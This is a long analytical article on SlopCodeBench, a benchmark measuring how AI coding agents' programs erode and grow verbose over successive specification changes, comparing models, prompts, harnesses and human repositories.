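In the largest group of failed checkpoints, the main feature worked but some detail of the new specification didn't. In the March results, tests of error handling accounted for most of the decline in pass rates over the course of a problem, while those on core tests held up fairly well. Only 26 checkpoints failed purely because of old tests, some through regressions and others through old mistakes that the agent had never fixed.

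The low strict rate therefore mostly reflects incomplete work. An agent that writes tidy code could get the same score by failing to handle an empty input file. Incomplete work still matters for unattended development, but it is a different problem from the decay Horthy describes.

Partial success was common. In March, Opus 4.5 passed 73% of tests on average but solved 10.9% of checkpoints. On the leaderboard, Opus 4.6 ties with GPT 5.5 on core tests at 65.3% but is well behind on the strict rate.

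Small gaps between models' scores don't mean much. The team ran Opus 4.5 with four versions of Claude Code and got strict rates from 7.5% to 10.9%. The March paper's main results used the best of these versions, and the leaderboard also shows the best version for each pairing of model and harness. Switching to a different harness can make a bigger difference. With the same reasoning setting, the Chinese model GLM 5.1 solved 9.7% of checkpoints in Claude Code and 5.6% in OpenCode, another coding harness.

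Two runs of the same model can also produce increasingly different results. *slop code bench*, the post that launched the benchmark, describes 21 repeated runs on three problems. The standard deviation of the test pass rate was about 12% of the average at the first checkpoint and 31% at the last. The post attributes this to early design decisions that compound. That is plausible, but later checkpoints are also harder, and when nearly every run passes the first tests, their pass rates can't differ much.

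### How the code got worse

A trajectory is the sequence of programs that one agent produces across all the checkpoints of one problem. In the revised paper, erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%, compared with 80% and 89.8% in the March figures. If the scores had changed at random, each would have risen in about half of the trajectories.

The cost per checkpoint grew 2.2 times over the course of a problem. This is weaker evidence of decay because, even if the code is in excellent condition, an agent has more of it to read at the eighth checkpoint than at the first, and usually a harder specification to meet.

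The revised paper illustrates erosion with a problem called forge, in which the agent builds a command-line program that tracks resources and allocates them on request. Snorkel's catalogue rates it as easy, though it has eight checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, Opus 4.7's `main()` function, the part that runs first, was 38 lines long and had a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 13, already over the cutoff of 10. By the end, it was 240 lines long and had a CC of 92. Under the benchmark's formula, its mass grew nearly 18-fold, from 13 × √38, or about 80, to 92 × √240, or about 1,425.

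In a well-organised command-line program, `main()` can stay short however many features the program has, because it reads the user's command and calls another function to carry it out. In the March paper's example, a problem called circuit_eval, the agent had to build a tool that simulates and simplifies digital circuits. Over eight checkpoints, Opus 4.6's `main()` grew from 84 lines to 1,099, and its CC rose from 29 to 285. Opus gave each new command its own branch inside the function, and nine of these branches repeated the same code for reading the user's options. The branch for the `opt` command was 312 lines long.

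A CC of 285 probably overstates how hard this function is to follow, since someone fixing `opt` can skip the other commands. But changing how the program reads options could require nine edits, which is what Horthy calls "shotgun surgery", here within a single function.

These were extreme cases of a general trend. In March, the average number of functions with a CC above 10 rose from 4.1 to 37.0 over the course of a problem, and the average CC of the most complex function rose from 27.1 to 68.2. Both averages would rise in almost any program that gains features, so the erosion score, which is a share, is more informative.

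Duplicated code built up in a similar way. *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post on Orlanski's website, describes how Opus 4.5 handled the same circuit problem. At the third checkpoint, the agent wrote a 65-line function to read the numbers in a circuit description. The next specification allowed a bit to be X as well as 0 or 1. The agent copied the whole function, changed the copy slightly to accept X, and kept both versions. It did much the same with the code that evaluates a circuit, which left two classes, of 150 and 193 lines, with nearly identical parts.

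The program grew from 627 lines to 5,204, and the agent never merged the two number-reading functions. It didn't have to edit either of them after the fourth checkpoint, because no later specification changed the number format again. The copy made the code longer, and another format change would have doubled the work. The benchmark can count such duplication as soon as it appears. Whether the duplication later causes problems depends on which features come next, and a problem with eight rounds gives little chance to observe this.

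### Does human code decay as well?

It does, though less often. The revised paper compares the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. The team also followed the human projects through their version histories and counted how many got worse:

| Measure | Agent trajectories that worsened | Human repositories that worsened |
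|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |

Erosion got worse in roughly three out of four agent trajectories, whereas human projects were about as likely to improve as to get worse. The verbosity result was much closer, and on its own might suggest that code gets wordier whoever writes it. The human projects also worsened by smaller margins. In the March version, median growth in verbosity from the first version of the code to the last was 43% for agents and 25% for people.

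March's smaller panel of 48 repositories gives a better idea of what the difference in verbosity consists of:

| Average | Human repositories | Agent checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Lines flagged as wasteful | 11% | 32% |
| Duplicated lines | 6% | 8% |
| Verbosity | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Erosion | 0.31 | 0.68 |

Nearly all of the gap came from long-winded patterns, which the team flagged using hand-written rules. Agents duplicated only slightly more code than people did. This makes the headline verbosity figure less worrying, because duplication is the more dangerous of the two faults. Over the course of a problem, though, duplication rose by 66%, while the density of flagged patterns rose by about 16%.

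The comparison has a serious weakness, which the March paper partly acknowledged when it said that the repositories were not a matched baseline. The agents wrote programs from scratch, while many of the human projects were years old and some had hundreds of thousands of lines. The erosion score is a share, so the same change moves it less in a large program. Suppose a small program has a total mass of 1,000, half of it in complex functions. Adding one sprawling function with a mass of 200 raises erosion from 0.50 to 700/1,200, or 0.58. Adding the same function to a program 100 times as large raises erosion only from 0.50 to 0.501, even though the new code is no better.

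The steps being compared also differ in size. Every checkpoint brings a substantial new requirement. For the human histories in March, the team sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each of 20 repositories. A commit may fix a typo or add a major feature, and two neighbouring samples may have hundreds of other commits between them. Comparing growth per step could therefore make either the agents or the humans look better than they should, and it is hard to tell which. The share of projects that worsened between the first and last samples avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the number of steps between them, but it still compares at most eight rounds with what may be years of work.

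The humans and the agents also had different goals. The maintainers of a popular library know that they and others will have to change it later, while the agents' standard instructions didn't ask for maintainable code. A sample of popular, maintained projects also leaves out most of the messy code that people wrote and abandoned.

The eight projects in March's panel with fewer than 1,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) are the closest to a fair comparison with the agents' code, since most had only a few thousand lines. Their erosion averaged 0.39, which is higher than the panel's average but far below the agents' 0.68. Two had no erosion, while a music-downloading bot called scdlbot scored 0.93, worse than the average agent. Eight projects are too few to settle much, but they suggest that size and age don't explain the whole gap. A proper test would give human programmers the same specifications,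 one at a time, with the same short instructions the agents had.

### Can better instructions stop it?

All of these results might reflect the standard prompt, which gave the agents no reason to write tidy code, so the team tried two others. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to keep its code clean, avoid giant functions and leave out unnecessary checks and comments. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told it to plan before coding, write the simple solution first, make sure it was correct and then refactor.

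In the revised paper, both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity, by up to a third at the start of a problem. They usually also reduced strict correctness somewhat, and the code generally kept degrading. GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the exception.

The March version reports that GPT 5.4's code was less eroded on all 20 problems and less verbose on 19 with the anti-slop prompt. The team detected no consistent change in its pass rates, but a full run cost $450 instead of $304. On one hard problem, writing a program that infers data transformations from examples, the cost rose from $35 to $99 and the pass rate fell from 37.2% to 27.1%. GPT 5.3 Codex cost no more with the new prompts, but its solutions to hard problems were somewhat less correct.

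A cleaner start helps even if the code then decays at the same speed. In an invented example, an agent's erosion rises from 0.50 to 0.70 over eight checkpoints. A better prompt that cuts the starting level by a third, to 0.33, and leaves the rate unchanged would bring the final level to 0.53. With the original prompt, the agent would reach roughly that level at the second checkpoint, so the better prompt would delay the erosion by about six rounds of work. That delay would hardly matter over the 200 features in Horthy's forecast.

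The finding that prompts don't change the rate of decay is less certain than the finding that they improve the initial code. In March, the team compared rates for two models on 20 problems and found no significant difference, but a modest one is still possible. The wording of the anti-slop prompt may also have limited its effect. From the second checkpoint on, it told the agent to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes below". An agent that obeyed would have left its old code alone, even though reorganising that code was the best way to stop the decay. The plan-first prompt did ask for refactoring, so this wording can't fully explain the result.

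Instructions may also move complexity around without reducing it. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Opus 4.8 make 60 successive changes to one part of a Java web application, many more rounds than any SlopCodeBench problem has. He repeated this ten times for each of five kinds of guidance and two frameworks. He works on one of the frameworks, OfficeFloor, so his comparison of the two needs some caution, but this interest is less likely to affect his finding about prompts. With Spring, the more conventional framework, a plain request for well-structured code changed how complexity was spread across the program, but total CC rose slightly, from 652 to 694.

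Sagenschneider also found that guidance about structure usually lowered strict correctness, even though the agent implemented each rule correctly in over 99% of cases. A few lasting mistakes are enough to cause this, and they could also explain the drop in strict correctness in SlopCodeBench's prompt experiment.

Feedback during the work had a much larger effect on erosion than instructions at the start. In November 2026, *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri) tested a plugin that measured the code after each turn in which an agent changed it. If a changed function had a CC above 6, the plugin named it and prompted the agent to simplify it. The team ran four newer models on 35 SlopCodeBench problems. For comparison, some runs got a general reminder after each turn, without measurements.

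With the reminder alone, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The reminder helped too, and accounted for most of Haiku's improvement. So a harness can stop this score from rising, at least over eight rounds. This counts against Horthy's claim in June that no amount of harness engineering would solve the problem, to the extent that the score measures what he was complaining about.

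How much the code improved is uncertain because the plugin instructed agents to lower almost exactly the quantity that the score measures, and splitting functions can be enough to lower it. Chapados and colleagues checked this by moving functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. Much of the gain therefore came from splitting functions, but the total number of branches in those models' programs also fell by 14% to 21%, and verbosity improved.

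The simpler code did not pass more of the hidden tests. In runs that combined the complexity reports with reports on which lines the agent's own tests had missed, the average pass rate on SlopCodeBench was 1.7 percentage points lower than with the reminder (95% interval from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 points higher). Chapados and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's programs are too small, and its sequences too short, for good structure to help.

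## Have newer models done better?

Newer models get more of SlopCodeBench right than models from around the start of 2026, and most of them duplicate less code. But their programs aren't consistently better organised, and one of the newest models has the highest structural erosion on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard gives only one erosion score for each run, so it's harder to tell how fast their code decays.

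### The runs behind the September figures

Salkever's article for the Agentic AI Foundation reported results on six problems with a total of 30 checkpoints. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed every test at 10 of the 30. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did so at eight checkpoints in one run and seven in another.

Horthy had posted the same counts on X on 5 August, five weeks before the article. Tabbit, which makes an AI browser, recorded the settings in a summary of that post, *SlopCodeBench: Sol ties Fable on strict long-horizon coding passes*, but marked them as unverified because it could not recheck the original. According to Tabbit, Horthy ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Kimi K3 in OpenCode through two hosting companies, Modal and Baseten. He ran each combination once and gave the agent a fresh session at every checkpoint, as in the benchmark's own runs. He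 disclosed a sponsorship and told Salkever that he was not endorsing either host.

One run each is very little evidence. Even if the checkpoints were independent, 10 passes out of 30 would be consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%. The real uncertainty is greater because one early mistake can spoil a whole problem. Horthy called the test "directional, not exhaustive", which seems right.

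It would be easy to set his 33% beside the 14.8% that GPT 5.5 scored in the paper and conclude that models had doubled their success rate within months. But HumanLayer's six problems were easier than the full set. Snorkel AI's catalogue rates the difficulty of all 36 problems, which makes it possible to compare the two samples:

| Difficulty | HumanLayer's checkpoints | All checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
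| Easy | 19 (63%) | 67 (34%) |
| Medium | 8 (27%) | 57 (29%) |
| Hard | 3 (10%) | 72 (37%) |

Snorkel also lists a run of GPT-5.6 Sol on the full set, using the same version of Codex as Horthy. Sol passed 28 of 196 checkpoints, or 14.3%. The choice of problems probably explains most of the gap between 14% and 33%, though luck and a different reasoning setting may have contributed.

Horthy's more important observation was that every model accumulated defects as the problems went on. Part of this is visible in the isolated passes, which ignore tests from earlier checkpoints. Tabbit reports 16 isolated passes for Fable and 14 for Sol, so Fable did the new work correctly at six checkpoints where at least one older test failed, and Sol did so at four. Some of those older tests may have failed because of mistakes the agent made at the start and never noticed, rather than damage it did later.

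The August run can show that mid-2026 models still leave defects when they work unattended. It included no older models, so it can't show whether the newer ones leave fewer.

### Old and new models on the same problems

HumanLayer has published a write-up on Opus 5 and another called *Benchmarking new models on slop code bench*. Comparing generations requires results for old and new models on the same problems, which Snorkel AI's leaderboard provides. By 21 November it had 34 runs, ten more than in June, and all ten new runs were of models newer than GPT 5.5.

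The table lists the OpenAI and Anthropic models, with each company's oldest version first. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, and "xhigh" is the level above "high". Sol and Astra are two of OpenAI's model lines.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Erosion | Verbosity | Duplicated lines | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2-Codex | High | 9.7% | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.9% | $0.85 |
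| GPT 5.3-Codex (3 runs) | High | 8.2–11.2% | 21.4–26.0% | 0.42–0.64 | 0.31–0.46 | 6.5–8.4% | $0.66–0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 (3 runs) | High | 9.2–10.7% | 23.5–25.5% | 0.28–0.51 | 0.24–0.33 | 4.7–7.4% | $0.72–0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.4% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Xhigh | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 4.7% | $3.84 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 | 2.5% | $1.25 |
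| GPT 6 Sol | Xhigh | 13.3% | 28.1% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 20.3% | $2.64 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 | 1.2% | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Xhigh | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 1.9% | $3.87 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.3% | $0.91 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.5% | $2.53 |
| Opus 4.6 | High | 9.7% | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 11.2% | $3.17 |
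| Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 9.3% | $2.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | Xhigh | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 3.3% | $7.91 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 8.5% | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Xhigh | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.2% | $4.17 |

GPT 5.3-Codex and GPT 5.4 each have three runs with the same harness version and effort level. These runs probably come from the paper's prompt experiment, since Orlanski and his colleagues tried the standard, anti-slop and plan-first prompts on both models. If so, each model's run with the highest erosion most likely used the standard prompt.

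The leaderboard doesn't include Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Gemini 4, although all three appear on other leaderboards on Snorkel's site. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are also missing.

### Correctness has improved

The clearest gains are on core tests, which cover the behaviour that each specification states outright. Opus 4.5 passed all of them at 58% of checkpoints, and Opus 5.5 at medium effort passed all of them at 74%. OpenAI's models rose from 56% with GPT 5.2-Codex to 71% with GPT 5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 also cost less than half as much as Opus 4.5 for the same work.

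Other developers' models improved even more. In OpenCode, the Chinese model GLM passed the core tests at 20% of checkpoints in version 5.1 and 66% in version 5.3, though the newer version ran at a higher effort setting. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 make the fairest comparison on the board, because they ran in the same version of the same harness at the same effort. The strict solve rate rose from 4.6% for K2.5 to 10.7% for K2.6. But erosion also rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.77, and duplication rose from 9.8% to 14.4%.

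The best strict solve rate has hardly moved since the spring. GPT 6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints at its higher setting, three more than GPT 5.5. That difference is too small to mean much, since changing only the version of Claude Code moved Opus 4.5's score by more than three percentage points.

This doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the strict rate responds slowly to improvement when models still miss many details. Take a problem with five checkpoints, and suppose an agent has the same independent chance p of doing each round's new work perfectly. Suppose also that it never breaks old code and never repairs an old mistake. It then passes the strict standard at a given checkpoint only if it has made no mistake so far, so its expected strict rate is

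(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) ÷ 5

This comes to about 6% with p at 0.22, close to GPT 5.2-Codex's isolated rate, and about 9% with p at 0.32, like GPT 5.6 Sol's. It reaches only 28% at p = 0.6, but 74% at p = 0.9. Actual strict rates are somewhat higher than the formula predicts, probably because successes cluster in the easier problems. But even though the imaginary agent's code never decays, it scores under 10% when it gets a third of the new work right.

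A program can miss the strict standard by only a few tests. The SlopCodeBench blog compared Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on circuit_eval, the digital-circuit problem, which was also one of HumanLayer's six. Both models' programs passed all 203 tests at the third checkpoint. At the eighth, Codex's program passed 554 of 557 and Opus's passed 553, so both fell short.

Newer agents complete more new features, but in about half of those cases something older is broken, and that share hasn't improved. Opus 4.5 passed all the new tests at 34 checkpoints, and at 16 of them (47%) at least one older test failed. For Opus 5.5 at medium effort, the figures are 30 of 58 (52%). The share is 56% for both GPT 5.2-Codex and GPT 5.6 Sol, and 48% for GPT 6 Astra at its higher setting.

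Some of the improvement may also come from training on Orlanski's public test scripts, though the modest strict scores suggest no model has memorised them wholesale.

### The code is less repetitive but not better organised

OpenAI's models seemed to be solving the problem of huge functions until the middle of the year. In what are probably the standard-prompt runs, erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2-Codex to 0.64, then 0.51, then 0.49 for GPT 5.5. It then rose to 0.66 for GPT 5.6 Sol. GPT 6 Sol at medium effort scored 0.79, the worst of all 34 runs.

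Different effort settings can't easily explain the reversal. Snorkel ran three models at both medium and xhigh effort, and each produced less eroded code at xhigh. GPT 5.6 Sol ran at a higher setting than GPT 5.5, so if anything it should have had an advantage.

Anthropic's models are harder to judge because they weren't all run at the same effort level. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 ran at high effort, and their erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76. Opus 5.5 wasn't run at high effort. It scored 0.70 at medium, the same as Opus 4.5 at high, and 0.50 at xhigh. At high effort it would probably score between those two, which would be an improvement on Opus 4.7, but perhaps a small one.

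The extra effort didn't make Opus 5.5's programs more correct. It passed three fewer checkpoints under strict scoring, while its cost per checkpoint rose more than fourfold. GPT 6 Sol passed four fewer at its higher setting. Both drops could be due to chance. Still, a team that pays for more reasoning may get tidier code without getting fewer bugs, as happened when GPT 5.4 got the anti-slop prompt.

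Orlanski had earlier described GPT-5.4's code as the cleanest of any GPT model he had tested, with less erosion and duplication than GPT-5.3's, but found that it failed more tests, including core ones. On the November leaderboard, GPT 5.4 is no longer behind on core tests, with rates of 61% to 63% against 57% to 62% for GPT 5.3-Codex. But its strict rate is no better, even in the run with the lowest erosion score on the board, 0.28.

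Duplication has improved more convincingly. About 10% of the lines in GPT 5.2-Codex's programs repeated other lines in the same program, compared with 1% to 2% for GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 at xhigh effort are also well below the older Opus models, though Opus 5.5 at medium effort isn't. Less duplication should reduce the risk of bugs like the one in the sales-tax example. GPT 6 Sol at xhigh effort is an exception, with 20% of its lines duplicated, compared with 2.5% at medium effort. A few programs with large copied sections could cause a jump like that, so the result is tentative until somebody repeats the run.

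Verbosity fell as well, to as low as 0.16 for GPT 6 Astra. That figure can't be compared with the human average of 0.15 in the March paper, because the rules for wasteful code have changed since then.

The changes to those rules also affect one of Horthy's more striking figures. Tabbit reports that in his August run, about 95% of the lines in Sol's final programs broke at least one rule, as did 86% of Fable's and around 80% of Kimi's. Horthy suspected that the rules were too aggressive, and the leaderboard supports him. Snorkel AI listed 25% of GPT 5.5's lines as flagged in June and 89% in November. Both figures appear to come from the same run, since the harness version and cost are the same, so the increase seems to come from the changed rules rather than the code.

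The November column is inconsistent with the one beside it. Verbosity is supposed to count every flagged line, so it should never be lower than the flagged share, but GPT 5.6 Sol has 89% of its lines flagged and a verbosity of 0.38. The two columns evidently use different rules. The flagged share is also between 76% and 93% for every model on the board, so it is little help in judging which of them writes better code.

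In the August run, Sol left 1,318 lines of Python tests in its folders, while the other agents tested with shell commands or temporary files, so the amounts of code they produced aren't directly comparable. Many teams would count the saved tests in Sol's favour, because a later session can rerun them to check whether it has broken something.

SlopCodeBench looks for duplicates only within the program, so its duplication score wouldn't count code that duplicates a function from a library, which is ready-made code that other people maintain. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports on new benchmarks in which agents wrote better code than before but rebuilt existing library functions in 73% to 100% of their solutions. When an agent writes its own date parser instead of using a library's, the team has to fix the parser's bugs itself.

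### Does the code decay more slowly?

Snorkel's leaderboard averages erosion across checkpoints, so it can't show whether a newer model degrades code more slowly or just writes better code from the start. Suppose one agent's erosion is 0.60 at all five checkpoints of a problem, while another's rises from 0.40 to 0.80 in equal steps. Both average 0.60, but only the second agent's code is getting worse. The fall from 0.73 for GPT 5.2-Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5 could therefore mean that the newer model starts with better code, degrades it more slowly, or both.

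The defects that accumulated in Horthy's August run don't settle this either, because they were failed tests, and uncorrected mistakes accumulate however well an agent organises its code.

In November results from Chapados and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 finished with an average erosion of 0.05 when given only the general reminder, so that average can't have risen by more than 0.05 over the whole problem. GPT-6 Luna, with the same reminder, finished at 0.70. Both are newer models from the same generation, so a model's age seems to be a poor guide to how much its code will erode as a program grows.

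A better test would have an old model and a new one continue the same half-finished program, preferably a messy one, so that the new model wouldn't have the advantage of a cleaner start. It would also directly test Horthy's explanation for the decay, which is that agents copy the bad patterns they find. If newer models cleaned up the existing code as they extended it, that explanation would be much harder to defend.

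### What is left of "still"

Horthy said in June that models had "not gotten much better" at improving the quality of a codebase. On SlopCodeBench's measures, he was wrong about OpenAI's models at the time but roughly right about Anthropic's. GPT 5.5, already on the leaderboard that month, showed far less erosion than GPT 5.2-Codex, while three successive versions of Opus had brought no improvement. HumanLayer had built its product with Claude Code, which may have influenced his impression. By November, Anthropic's newest models could produce better-organised code than their predecessors, at least with enough reasoning, while OpenAI's had lost much of GPT 5.5's improvement.

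His September claim, as Salkever put it, was that agents "still tend to degrade" a codebase over a long run of changes. The November leaderboard gives him some support. No model passed every test at more than about one checkpoint in six, and the lowest erosion among the newest models was 0.47, about one and a half times the 0.31 average for human projects in the March paper. But these scores measure how good the code was, and his claim is about whether it got worse. The best evidence on that is still the revised paper's finding that erosion rose in 77% of trajectories, though the newest model it counted was GPT 5.5. Erosion probably also rises with most later models when nobody asks them for tidy code, since several of them write code as eroded as the models in that sample did. Haiku 5.5's result suggests that, for some models, a short reminder may prevent most of the degradation.

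## Do these scores show that code becomes harder to maintain?

The scores alone don't show that code becomes harder to maintain. If eroded code is harder to change, an agent that extends it should fail more tests or spend more money than one that extends tidy code. Orlanski and his colleagues tested this in an appendix to the revised *SlopCodeBench* paper and found almost no link between a program's structural erosion and the agent's success at the next checkpoint. Other researchers have since given agents the same task twice, once on human code and once on agents' code. The agents usually do worse on agents' code. Unrepaired bugs explain much of the difference, and the evidence that bad structure adds to it is mixed.

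### What erosion predicts

The appendix compares several measures of the code at one checkpoint with the agent's pass rate and the cost of its work at the next. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in an exact straight-line relationship, −1 means that one falls as the other rises in such a relationship, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
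|---|---|---|
| Structural erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |
| CC of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Average CC | −0.046 | 0.218 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. Erosion accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost and almost none of the variation in pass rates, while lines of code account for 25% and 4%. Line count is therefore a better guide than erosion to which programs will give an agent trouble next.

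An unlucky choice of formula doesn't explain this. The team tried three complexity cutoffs with three ways of weighting a function's length. The best of the nine combinations had a correlation of −0.136 with the next pass rate, still weaker than that of a plain line count, and it was worse at predicting cost than the published version.

The comparison unfairly favors lines of code, though, because a program is usually longest near the end of a problem, where the work is harder and costlier anyway. The correlation therefore doesn't show that shortening a program would make the next change more likely to succeed.

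Erosion could also have a real effect that the figure doesn't show. The correlations apparently don't adjust for which model did the work, and a strong model can succeed despite messy code. Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 67% of checkpoints with an average erosion of 0.75, while GPT 5.4 Mini passed them at 53% with an erosion of 0.66. Combining results from such models would make erosion look harmless even if each model did better on tidier code.

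An experiment avoids that problem by changing the code and measuring the effect. In the plugin experiment by Chapados and colleagues, erosion fell almost to zero, but the programs did not pass more hidden tests than before. The programs may have been too small for this result to be decisive, but it shows no sign of the benefit that a good measure of maintainability should predict.

The benchmark's description of the code still holds despite these problems. Agents do concentrate complexity in a few functions, and the solve rates don't depend on the erosion formula. But the fact that erosion rose in 77% of trajectories doesn't show that 77% of these programs became harder to maintain.

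Orlanski and his colleagues rejected the Maintainability Index, an older formula that combines several measurements into one score, because they wanted to track two specific faults separately. That is a good reason to measure erosion if the aim is to describe how code changes. To show that the change does harm, the paper cites earlier software-engineering research that links this kind of accumulation to slower and costlier maintenance. That leaves open whether maintenance also becomes slower and costlier when agents do it.

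Sagenschneider also complains that the score doesn't account for where in a program the complexity sits. A tangled function that every request passes through counts the same as an equally tangled one that nobody touches. In his experiment, the architecture he favours had the worse erosion score of the two under four of the five kinds of guidance. He has an interest in discounting that result, but four of the five differences were small enough to be due to chance, even with ten runs for each combination. Anyone comparing two models on one run each should expect similar noise.

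### Other ways to measure sloppy code

The software company Earendil gave an employee with a background in physics the job of finding a better measure. Sebastian (2026) reviewed the options in *If coding is solved, what now?* and was disappointed by how much of the industry relies on "vibes".

The most common method is to ask another language model to judge the code. Sebastian reports that when a model rates code from 1 to 10, the result is little better than a random number. Asking it to choose between two solutions works better, but renaming the solutions can change its preference. He admits to exaggerating a little and says that larger models have less of this problem. His objection still matters for unattended development, because a company that replaces human reviewers with agents depends on this kind of judgment.

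Sebastian thinks human judges would be best, setting aside differences in engineers' ability, but they are too slow and expensive for training models or running large benchmarks. The simplest measure he tried, the change in the number of lines, worked surprisingly well, which fits the correlations in the appendix. It would stop working as soon as anyone rewarded agents for keeping that number low, since an agent can save lines by cramming several steps into one or leaving out error handling.

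He also found SlopCodeBench's two scores promising because they separate established projects from agents' code quite well. Some of his own casually prompted projects had verbosity scores of up to 0.4 and erosion scores of up to 0.75, similar to the benchmark's programs. This suggests that the benchmark's artificial tasks don't explain the high scores. But a score can separate agents' code from human code without measuring maintainability. Counting some harmless stylistic habit, such as frequent use of a particular kind of comment, might separate them just as well.

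### From eight rounds to months of production work

Even a perfect score would describe small Python programs after three to eight rounds of work. Horthy is talking about months of changes to a product that people use. The differences between the two settings don't all push the result in the same direction:

| In SlopCodeBench | In the work Horthy describes | Likely effect on the benchmark's result |
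|---|---|---|
| Three to eight rounds | Perhaps hundreds of changes | Understates decay |
| One agent works at a time | Several people and agents may change the code at once | Understates decay |
| The program runs alone in a container | The product has users, stored data and outages | Understates the cost of decay |
| Authors chose requirements that strain early decisions | Many features have little to do with one another | Overstates decay |
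| Nobody tells the agent about failed tests | Tests, monitoring and users report many faults | Overstates lasting defects |
| Instructions are minimal | People often write specifications and plans | Overstates decay |
| The agent starts from an empty folder | The codebase is often large and partly human-made | Could go either way |

The number of rounds probably matters most. Suppose each change makes the next one a quarter of a percentage point less likely to succeed. After eight changes the loss is two points, which a single run of each model would hardly detect, but after 200 it is 50 points. A short benchmark could therefore miss a slow decline. It could also pick up an early decline that soon levels off, in which case extrapolating to 200 changes would greatly overstate the loss.

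The effect of size is harder to guess. An established codebase gives an agent good patterns to copy, whereas a SlopCodeBench agent has only its own first attempt. But an agent can read nearly all of a small program before changing it. In a product with half a million lines, it may miss a function it should reuse and write another.

In the April 2026 post *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper*, the blogger arefiva accepts the findings but objects to the sparse instructions and missing context, arguing that the results show what happens when people take human thinking out of the work. An agent that inherits code without its history can't tell deliberate choices from accidental ones, so it adds a patch where it should reorganise. In arefiva's method, a person writes down for each task which files to touch, which patterns to follow, what existing code to reuse and which edge cases to handle. Asking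 for "clean code" supplies none of this, which arefiva sees as the reason better prompts improved the agents' first versions but didn't stop the decay.

This is a fair objection to citing the benchmark against AI-assisted programming in general. It weakens Horthy's case less, since he is warning about roughly this kind of development, done without human thinking. But people at HumanLayer wrote specifications and read plans during the CodeLayer experiment, so even in his own failed attempt, agents had more guidance than they do in SlopCodeBench.

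The benchmark's tests of two more careful prompts give a partial answer. But neither prompt explained the program's design or the reasons behind it, so the tests didn't try arefiva's remedy. Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, provides some of what arefiva wants.

### Counting later failures

Several groups have measured what happens as agents keep changing real projects, instead of using static scores. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of history from 68 open-source Python repositories, covering an average of 233 days and 71 commits each. The agents start with the code from the beginning of a stretch and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests from the end. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them.

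The benchmark scores each round by how much of the gap in passing tests between the old and new versions the agents have closed. Suppose the old version passes 60 tests and the new one passes 100. If the agents' code passes 80 after a round, they have closed half the gap and score 0.5. If it passes only 45, they have lost a quarter of the original 60 and score −0.25. The EvoScore averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, so that an agent gains little from early progress that it later undoes.

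Most of the 20 models broke working code in over three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided such regressions in more than half of the tasks. Newer models consistently scored higher than older ones from the same company, which counts against Horthy's June claim about newer models.

SWE-CI is weaker evidence that the work gets harder as the agents' changes build up. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Agents also tend to meet the easy requirements early and the hard ones later, so some increase would be likely even in perfectly maintained code. The number of regressions is probably inflated too, because the programmer agent isn't allowed to run any tests, a restriction few real teams would impose.

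The study also scored the finished code. On tasks they had solved, 15 of the 20 models usually beat the human developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 usually did worse than the developers on the Maintainability Index. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents write code that is superficially clean but too complex. That may be right, but the conclusion relies on another static formula, which also needs proof that low-scoring code causes trouble.

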